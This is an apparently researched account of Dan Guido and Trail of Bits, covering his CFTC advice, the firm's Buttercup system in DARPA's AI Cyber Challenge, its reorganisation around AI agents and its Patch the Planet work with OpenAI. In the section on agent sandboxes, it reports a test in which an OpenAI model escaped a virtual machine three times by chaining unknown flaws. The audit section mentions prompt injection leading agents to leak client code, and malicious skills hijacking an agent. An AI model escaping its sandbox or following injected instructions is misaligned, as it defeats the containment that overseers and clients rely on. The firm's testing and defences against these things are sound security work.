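Guido's staff did this research. He contributed to the public discussion of AI himself, partly by advising the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates markets in futures and other derivatives. He joined its Technology Advisory Committee in March 2023 and spoke first about blockchains. In Trail of Bits' *What we told the CFTC about blockchain threats* (2023), he wrote that AI was "not a viable solution" to blockchains' security problems because it was probabilistic rather than precise.

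On 18 July 2023 he spoke to the committee about AI. The CFTC's *Minutes of the July 18, 2023 Meeting* record that he and Timothy Gallagher, chief security officer of the investigations firm Nardello & Co., became co-chairs of the committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity.

Guido (2023) argued in *How AI will affect cybersecurity* that AI could change the balance between attack and defence by making some attacks much easier. He thought the models of mid-2023 already let a mid-level practitioner work at an expert's level on some tasks. In his view, they suited jobs that needed broad knowledge and tolerated mistakes, such as documenting a function or writing a phishing email, but were poor at jobs that needed mastery and correctness, such as finding and exploiting an unknown iPhone flaw.

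He expected attackers to gain most in the near term, and said the first defences to suffer would be bug bounties, phishing defences, antivirus software, intrusion detection and attribution (identifying who is behind an attack). His clearest example was phishing, because AI could write each target a personal message in their own language, without the clumsy writing that people have long relied on as a warning sign.

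His prediction about bug bounties has held up in at least one case. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, closed their bounty programme after AI-written reports of unconfirmed bugs overwhelmed them.

Guido also told the committee that regulation alone could not solve these problems, and that restricting access to models would not work because capable open models were already available. This is a good argument about the models already released in 2023, but restricting a much stronger model later might still help.

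Guido said that people tended to regard AI as either magical or useless, and that the available tests measured programming. He asked for benchmarks that compared models with the best existing security tools and with human experts, and for a classification that linked each advance in AI to the risks and opportunities it created. His staff had already run one such comparison, a four-month trial of OpenAI's Codex in smart contract audits, which Trail of Bits called Toucan, and a far larger test began that year.

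### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, was a contest between cyber reasoning systems, like the earlier Cyber Grand Challenge. A system proves that a vulnerability exists by producing an input that makes the program fail. To check a patch, the system rebuilds the program, confirms that the input no longer makes it fail, and runs the program's tests to see that nothing else has broken.

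*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, points out that the earlier contest had used programs written for a contrived computer architecture. This time the targets were real open-source projects in C and Java, and the teams could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

In Trail of Bits (2024), Guido explained why the firm had entered DARPA's competition. "There's just too much code to look through," he said, and the number of security engineers had not grown with it. The firm was one of seven small businesses to which DARPA gave $1 million each, and nineteen engineers worked on its system, Buttercup. Brown was the lead designer, working with Ian Smith, and Riccardo Schirone led the work on patching. Guido spoke for the project but does not appear on the firm's list of the team.

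In the August 2024 semifinal, each system had four hours and $100 of LLM queries per challenge. The targets included the Linux kernel and the web server nginx. Trail of Bits (2024) counted 39 teams. Buttercup finished in the top seven, each of which received $2 million to prepare for the final.

The final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on LLMs. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, the most thorough study of the contest, describe 48 scored challenges. Systems had to search an entire program in 16 of them and examine a recent change in the other 32. A proof earned up to two points and a patch up to six, and late submissions earned less. A system could also earn up to one point for judging whether a static analyser's alert was genuine, and up to seven for correctly linking the findings that belonged to one bug, though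 it lost points for wrong links.

Teams lost part of their score for incorrect submissions. Zhang and colleagues report reductions that fit the formula (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a team's submissions on a challenge that were correct. A team that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost nothing. At 50 percent it lost about 6 percent of its points, and at 40 percent it lost about 13 percent.

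### One bug, from discovery to patch

One of the planted bugs was an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d. According to Zhang and colleagues, several teams had the right tool for detecting it, but only Buttercup handled it correctly.

Suppose a decoder reads a video's width and height from the file and multiplies them to work out how much memory it needs. It stores the result as a signed 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the file gives both dimensions as 50,000 pixels, the result is 2.5 billion, which wraps round to a negative number and makes the decoder's later calculations incorrect.

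Buttercup starts with conventional tools. It compiles the decoder with sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program when it performs an illegal operation. The usual sanitizer checks for memory misuse and would not detect the multiplication, so Buttercup also needs one that checks arithmetic. Static analysis tools index the code so that later stages can look up any function and its callers. A fuzzer then starts feeding generated files to the decoder.

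Random data is rarely a valid video, so the decoder would reject most of these files immediately. To avoid this, the LLM reads the code and writes short Python scripts that produce well-formed videos, some with extreme dimensions. The fuzzer varies those files until one triggers the arithmetic check. Buttercup submits that file as its proof and discards others that crash the decoder in the same way.

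LLM agents, each with a narrow task, then write the patch. One uses the crash report and the code index to find the cause. Another chooses a strategy, such as checking the dimensions before the multiplication, and a third writes the code. Conventional tools then rebuild the decoder, test it on up to 15 files that had caused crashes, and run the project's tests. If anything fails, another agent analyzes the failure and sends the work back with advice.

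A narrow patch might reject only frames of exactly 50,000 by 50,000. That would stop the original file, but a frame of 60,000 by 40,000 would still cause an overflow. To catch this, the organisers tested each patch on the crashing inputs that all the teams had found. Trail of Bits welcomed this rule in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). A patch that calculates the size in 64 bits and rejects anything too large would pass, as long as ordinary videos still played.

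Brown explained this division of labour in OpenSSF's *Buttercup’s Hybrid Approach* (2026). He said LLMs were poor at finding a crashing input just by looking at code, while fuzzers were good at it but slow. There were no great conventional tools for writing patches. He had half expected the contest to rely too much on AI and fail, and the quality of the patches surprised him. He added that the models had probably seen these open-source projects in training, which made the task easier.

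The team used only cheaper models without extended reasoning because it thought a well-divided problem did not need more. That was a sensible choice in 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become much better at finding and fixing bugs by early 2026, which allows simpler designs.

### Second place

DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025. Buttercup had found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19, and Trail of Bits won $3 million. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, came first, and the security company Theori came third. The table uses figures from Trail of Bits and from Zhang and colleagues, except for the bug and patch counts for Team Atlanta and Theori and the last row, which are calculated from those figures.

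| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Prize | $4 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Vulnerabilities proved | 43 | 28 | 34 |
| Patches accepted | 31 | 19 | 20 |
| Share of patches correct | 84% | 79% | 32% |
| Spending on LLMs | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Total spending | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
| Spending per point | $263 | $181 | $151 |
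| Spending per accepted patch | $3,330 | $2,080 | $1,590 |

Guido wrote the firm's announcement (Trail of Bits, 2025), which praised Buttercup's "remarkable efficiency". Buttercup cost much less per point than the winner, but Theori's entry cost even less. These costs exclude two years of engineers' pay.

The average cost of a success across all the teams is less clear. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, put it at about $152. Total spending was $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes, but only about 430 of the submissions that Zhang and colleagues counted were correct. Their count leaves out duplicates, and one team alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single bug. Without duplicates, the average is about $840.

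Trail of Bits took second place ahead of Theori because its submissions were more accurate. Theori proved more bugs and had more points before penalties, but two-thirds of its patches were wrong, and it lost 16.3 points to Trail of Bits' 0.6. Guido had guessed this before the data came out. His figure of 90 percent accuracy is roughly right for Buttercup's submissions as a whole, but five of its 24 patches failed.

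The gap to first place probably had more to do with reliability. Buttercup's score levelled off after the third of seven phases, while Team Atlanta kept scoring to the end. Zhang and colleagues think Buttercup probably stalled because of Wireshark, a network analysis program whose compiled files took up about a terabyte and could crash a system that managed its disks badly. Several of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, but they had the organisers' database and discussed the contest with every team. If they are right, Trail of Bits again lost points to an engineering problem, as it had with its slow patches in 2015.

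### What planted bugs could not show

The organisers wrote most of the bugs, modelling them on old ones, so that no LLM could have learned the answers in training. This also let them measure what share of the bugs the teams found, which is impossible with real code because nobody knows how many bugs it contains. Together the teams found 54 of the 70 planted bugs, or 77 percent, and patched 43.

Planted bugs may also be easier to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer under laboratory conditions and found 34 of the 63 planted bugs in the scored challenges. Two simple AI agents, given the crashing inputs, correctly patched about half. Some of the bugs were backdoors marked with the word "flag", and a patch only had to delete them. When a challenge involved a recent change containing a planted bug, the change was at most about 1,400 lines long, which narrowed the systems' search.

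The teams found real bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. Guido's announcement mentions one such find by Buttercup. These finds show that the systems could discover unknown flaws in widely used software, but one find is little evidence of how often Buttercup would do so, or how many false leads a maintainer would have to check.

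### The open-source release

DARPA required every finalist to publish its code. The firm does not maintain the version of Buttercup that competed, which depended on contest infrastructure that has since shut down. But before the results came out, its engineers spent a month on a separate version for ordinary users. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) says that this version runs on a laptop with eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and needs a paid account with an LLM provider. It finds and patches a planted bug in a sample program in under ten minutes.

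Guido called Buttercup "production-ready". Brown said the firm would set aside a significant part of the prize to maintain it, and that outsiders had contributed a few small changes in the first month or so. In November 2025 Guido and Schirone gave a workshop talk on making Buttercup usable for everyone, listed in Trail of Bits' *Buttercup* as "AIxCC Floating All Boats".

By March 2026 Chin and colleagues had found that all seven finalists' systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". That is too harsh on Buttercup, since their own comparison credits it with a standalone version. They also complained that nobody can combine one team's patcher with another team's fuzzer without rebuilding one of them, which is true of Buttercup. They wrote a common framework to solve this and moved Team Atlanta's system to it first. Running on the framework, that system found ten previously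 unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

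## Reorganising around AI agents and working with OpenAI, 2026

In 2025 Guido told his staff that Trail of Bits would use AI in all its work and redesign the company around it. He told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that about 5 percent of them supported the plan, about 20 percent actively resisted, and the other 75 percent went along in public while hoping that management would lose interest. Five percent of a firm of about 140 people is seven, but nineteen engineers worked on Buttercup, the firm's AI bug finder. Either his estimate is rough, or some of those engineers did not want AI in their own daily work.

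Guido described the year that followed in a talk in March 2026 and in an essay based on it, *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*, which the newsletter tl;dr sec published on 31 March. He began with a survey of some 6,000 executives, about 90 percent of whom reported that AI had had no measurable effect on employment or productivity at their firms. Guido thought AI worked but most companies used it badly, because they handed out chatbot licences and changed nothing else.

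### Three levels and four biases

Guido distinguishes three levels of adoption. In an AI-assisted company, employees use a chatbot to draft emails or summarise documents, and do the same work a little faster. In an AI-augmented company, managers have changed the order of work, so that an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and reading the results) might review code before a person does. He calls a company AI-native if its whole design assumes that AI takes part in the work. Its experts write down what they know in a form that agents can use, and each audit makes the next one faster. Guido had long wanted never to find the same bug twice, and recording expertise for agents extends that goal to knowledge that is hard to turn into a static analyser.

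He blamed the resistance on four biases that psychologists have studied. Self-enhancing bias leads experts to credit their successes to their own judgment and blame their failures on circumstances, and Guido thinks it gets worse with seniority. Identity threat arises when a tool seems to replace a skill that people define themselves by. In an experiment he cites, people who saw themselves as cooks rejected a kitchen machine that "does the cooking for you", but accepted it when it was advertised as helping them cook better. Intolerance for imperfection makes people abandon an algorithm after one visible mistake, even if it still forecasts better than a person. Opacity makes people distrust an AI system because they cannot follow its reasoning, although they understand a doctor's reasoning hardly any better.

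This explanation hardly accounts for auditors who had tried the tools and found them poor. Guido himself had told the CFTC's committee in 2023 that language models were bad at work requiring mastery and correctness, such as auditing. Models had improved a lot by 2025, but someone who still held his earlier view was not necessarily biased.

### The six parts of the system

Guido built what he calls an operating system for the company, in six parts. The simplest is a standard tool, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, which everyone uses so that the firm can support one set of configurations instead of forty.

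Trail of Bits' AI handbook lists which tools employees may use on which data and explains the risk behind each rule. Employees may use the code editor Cursor on client code only in blockchain work, and they may not record legally privileged client meetings. The explanations are meant to deal with opacity, and they also let the company give every client the same answer about what happens to its code.

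Trail of Bits rates employees from zero to three on a maturity matrix, with separate criteria for engineers, auditors, salespeople and project managers. An auditor at level three runs agents that analyse a whole codebase, sort the findings and draft the report. Level zero is for people who refuse to use AI, which Guido treats as a disagreement on principle, not a lack of skill. He had "hard conversations" with them, and some left the company. Employees who could lose their jobs for refusing had little choice, although Guido presents the hackathons in his talks as an alternative to ordering people to use AI.

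The hackathons run for two or three days every two months. Employees work in pairs so that someone reviews every change. At the first, they cleared old complaints and outdated components from the firm's public code, a chore that most were glad to hand off. At the second, engineers had to let Claude Code act without asking permission for each step. A later one focused on agents that an auditor can assign a task to run in the background, producing a working exploit or a draft finding.

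After each hackathon, one or two people collect whatever is reusable. Most of it becomes skills, which are written procedures for an agent with examples, limits and a way to check the output. A senior engineer wrote one for constant-time analysis, which looks for cryptographic code whose running time reveals something about a secret key. The author gets credit whenever a colleague uses it, and Guido relies on this credit to counter the identity threat. By March 2026 the firm had 201 skills, many of which it publishes. It also keeps a vetted collection of skills by outsiders, because a malicious skill could take over an employee's agent.

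The remaining part makes it safer to let agents work unsupervised. They run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake cannot damage the employee's computer. The firm also blocks any software package less than seven days old, because security companies usually discover malicious packages within hours. The delay is clever and takes little effort, but it only works while other people install new packages sooner. Sandboxes have become less reassuring since the essay came out. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* links to a test in which staff asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that people use as a sandbox for agents. The model escaped three times, the last time by combining three previously unknown flaws it had found.

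### An audit with agents

Trail of Bits auditors review client code with Claude Code in a sandbox. For sensitive clients, the agents have no web access, so a prompt injection cannot make them send the code to an outsider. Guido calls this protection a blunt instrument but does not yet have a better one.

The auditor then starts many agents at once, each looking for one kind of flaw. The firm's internal skills cover more than twenty kinds, including rounding errors like the one behind the Balancer theft. The agent with that skill reports that the contract rounds withdrawals up. If three equal shares own 100 indivisible units, each share is worth 33⅓ units, but the first person to withdraw gets 34. The agent rates the flaw critical, as models tend to do without rules for severity.

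The auditor reproduces the error and works out whether a thief could profit from it. If each withdrawal gains less than one tiny unit and costs more than that in fees, the finding is minor. If the thief can repeat the withdrawal thousands of times in one transaction, they could empty the pool. The auditor decides the severity, writes up the finding, and adds anything the agent missed to the skill, so that it can be used for the next client.

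### What the figures count

Guido's best-known figure is a rise from about 15 bugs a week to 200 for "certain clients", where the codebase and the scope of the work allow it. He does not define a bug or say how many of the 200 were serious, so the number may include many flaws that no attacker could exploit. He says an auditor validates every AI-found bug that goes into a client's report.

Across the company, AI is the first to find about 20 percent of the bugs that reach clients. That figure is consistent with the 200-bug weeks only if those weeks are rare or many of their bugs never reach a report. If agents found the extra 185 bugs in such a week, and auditors elsewhere kept finding 15 a week without AI, one such week of auditing in fifty would bring AI's share across the company to 20 percent. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than a thirteenfold increase in the firm's output.

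Guido also credits AI for his salespeople's productivity. Each brings in $7 million to $8 million a year, against an industry norm of $2 million to $4 million. He gives no figure for the team before the change, so AI's share of the difference is unknown. He worries more about how the firm charges. Consultants bill for time on the assumption that it roughly reflects expertise, but that assumption fails if one auditor with good agents can do the work of many. In March he expected the firm's pricing and the scope of its audits to change within a year.

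### The Miden audit

Fredrik Dahlgren, an engineer at the firm, described using AI agents to build tools for an audit, work that a weekly bug count would not measure. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) recounts a review of the Miden VM, which runs a program and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it ran correctly. The review included a library of cryptographic functions written in Miden's own assembly language, a very low-level language with almost no tools. The code was not finished, so the auditors had six months to prepare, and they spent that time having agents build the tools.

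In Miden assembly, each instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack of values and puts its result back there. The code does not name the values, so a reader has to remember what is on the stack at every line. Within days, Claude built a working add-on for the auditors' code editor that showed what each instruction does to the stack. A decompiler, which translates the assembly into more readable code, took months and more than 100 AI-written changes. Some procedures were impossible to translate reliably, so the team settled for a subset that the tool could translate correctly. Claude wrote the code and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. Other agents then translated randomly chosen procedures, compared the results with the originals, and turned each discrepancy into a permanent test.

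With these tools the team found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money from Miden accounts. The program didn't check a value supplied by the prover, the party that runs the program and produces the proof. Division shows why this is dangerous. To divide 17 by 5, a program can let the prover supply the quotient and remainder, then check that 5 times the quotient plus the remainder is 17. The right answer, 3 remainder 2, passes, but so does 2 remainder 7 unless the program also checks that the remainder is less than 5.

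The agents also modelled the machine in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and produced 95 proofs that parts of the library are correct. Unlike tests, these proofs cover every possible input, provided that the model matches the real machine. Trail of Bits had built tools for its audits since 2012, but a decompiler for one client's private language would once have been hard to justify. The Miden work made a deeper review practical, whereas Guido's weekly figures concern finding more bugs in the same time.

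### Finding bugs and judging them

Guido was not impressed when Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention for its ability to find bugs. In a 2026 podcast interview, excerpted in *Dan Guido on AI*, he said that 15 or 20 AI systems could already find "an effectively unlimited number of bugs" by the summer of 2025. He was right that AI could find many bugs before Mythos, but Trail of Bits came second in the DARPA competition he said it had won with one of these systems.

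Guido thinks the hard part now is deciding which bugs matter. In his AI Council talk, *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)* (2026), he says that an AI company he does not name sends his firm hundreds of bugs a week, after reviewing them and keeping only those it considers high-severity or critical. Trail of Bits cannot reproduce about 10 percent, and another 10 percent are false alarms. Some 20 percent already have a patch, and 15 percent drop from critical to medium, which leaves 45 percent. The patched and downgraded bugs were real, so the models were wrong about whether a bug existed only about a fifth of the time, but they were much worse at judging its importance.

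A program does the first checks for about $5 per bug. It fetches the latest version of the code, reruns the exploit, and looks for duplicates and existing patches. People then have to work out whether an attacker could use the bug in the client's actual setup, perhaps in combination with others. Guido says models are "really bad" at that. He sells this kind of judgment, so he benefits if it is scarce. But the rejected reports are good evidence that he is right about current models, though they are little guide to what models will be able to do in a few years.

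### Attack and defence

Guido expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers in the medium term. In another excerpt from the podcast, he argued that AI is good at recognising patterns, so a company that feeds all its data into an AI system will be able to spot the unusual activity that reveals an attack. He had praised El Jefe for much the same reason in 2012. He is less optimistic about the near term, and warned in *Dan Guido on cybersecurity* that many more companies would face attacks through unknown flaws within twelve months and that none of them were prepared. In 2023 he had also expected attackers to gain first.

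Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, thinks defenders will keep falling behind. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, Ellis (2026) argues that an attacker needs only computing power and ideas, and still succeeds if 997 of 1,000 automated attacks fail. A defender has to get changes through approvals, compliance reviews and budgets, and one bad patch can stop a company's payroll or a hospital's systems. An attacker can let an agent loose in a large company's network, but the company would never let its own agent rewrite the firewall rules unsupervised. Ellis also points to old equipment that is hard to update, such as an airport computer still running Windows XP.

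Guido and Ellis disagree partly because they have different companies in mind. Guido assumes that a company has its data in one place and can act on what the AI detects. Ellis describes organisations that do not know what equipment they own. Such organisations are very common, and an alert does not help much if the repair takes months, so Ellis has the stronger case for most existing networks. Guido's case is more convincing for companies that can reorganise the way his did.

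### Patch the Planet

On 22 June 2026 Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a programme with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. OpenAI provides money and unlimited use of its models. Trail of Bits assigned 25 engineers, about a fifth of its staff, to the programme for the opening week, according to *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*.

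The engineers direct OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.5-Cyber, which do most of the searching. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the engineers then review every security issue by hand before they report it. They reproduce the evidence, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. Then they write a patch, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it and when to disclose the flaw.

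Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports the results of the first week. Across 19 projects, including Python, Go and curl, the engineers found hundreds of bugs, filed 51 public issues and proposed 64 changes, of which maintainers had accepted 37. Some of the changes were tests, security scanners or new features, so 37 is not a count of repaired vulnerabilities. However, the public counts leave out flaws the engineers reported privately.

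In one project, GPT-5.5-Cyber set up a complete fuzzing system for the compression library zlib in under a day. The firm estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two or three weeks. Engineers also had Codex compare cryptographic libraries that implement the same standards. If one library accepts a certificate that another rejects, at least one of them is probably wrong, so engineers can spot a likely bug without knowing the right answer in advance. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, fixed all eight flaws in a private report within hours.

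Most repairs have taken longer. On 5 November the programme's tracker listed 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, and 1,376 of them, or 67 percent, still had no patch. Engineers had written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 472. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI拟收购安全初创公司Trail of Bits*, reported 1,137 issues on 13 October, 76 percent of them without a patch. If both counts use the same definition, the share without a patch fell in those three weeks, but the number grew by about 500 because the programme found bugs faster than it wrote patches, even though patching had sped up.

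Anthropic's comparable programme, Project Glasswing, had the same problem. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws the project had reported had a patch, and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

### Can AI write the patches?

AI could also write the patches needed to clear such a backlog, and researchers at the password manager company 1Password tested how well it does this on six complex, recently disclosed vulnerabilities. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet used ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and varied how much correct information the models received. Of 6,080 patches, 53.9 percent left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or did both, as Tarre (2026) reported in *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*. Only 26 percent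 fixed the flaw completely without unwanted changes to the program's behaviour.

Trail of Bits published a rebuttal in September. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, its main objections were that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the models used only their default reasoning settings. In the firm's reanalysis, 86 percent of 3,067 patches blocked the exploit that came with the vulnerability. But a narrow patch can block that exploit and leave the flaw open to others, so 86 percent is an upper limit on the share of patches that fixed the vulnerability.

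The argument was partly among former colleagues. Suha Sabi Hussain, who had helped discover the image-scaling attack before leaving Trail of Bits, criticised the study's arithmetic and its neglect of earlier research. Hussain also notes in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) that all three of the study's authors had last worked at Trail of Bits.

Agents do better on easier flaws. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, the best agents correctly patched about 45 of 63 flaws, or 71 percent, in a varied set that the team had not chosen for difficulty. At that rate, more than a quarter of the patches a maintainer accepted unread would be bad. Neither study measured Patch the Planet, where engineers check the work first. One maintainer quoted on the programme's website said the patches needed only minor changes, but the tracker has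 no category for rejected patches, so outsiders cannot calculate how many fail.

### OpenAI's interest in buying the firm

In October 2026 The Information reported in *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, citing people familiar with the matter. The reporters could not learn the price. OpenAI wanted a substantial cybersecurity business, and Trail of Bits has people who do the checking that OpenAI's models still need. OpenAI does not appear to have completed a deal by early December.

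A sale to OpenAI would make it harder for Trail of Bits to act as an independent auditor. The firm has worked for other AI companies, auditing Gradio for Hugging Face and reviewing a private AI service for Meta's WhatsApp before its launch, and it has published an attack on Google's Gemini. Client reviews can require access to unreleased code, which a competitor of OpenAI would have good reason not to show to an OpenAI subsidiary. The firm's staff also rely on Claude Code, and Guido says they have access to the restricted security models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic might not give that access to a company owned by its rival.

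Clients would also have to wonder whether the firm would publish a serious flaw in OpenAI's products. OpenAI's money already raises a milder form of this problem. When Trail of Bits disputed 1Password's findings, it was defending AI-written patches while OpenAI was paying it to run a programme that produces them. The problem is milder because readers can check the firm's objections against the published study, whereas they could not check a decision to keep quiet about a flaw.
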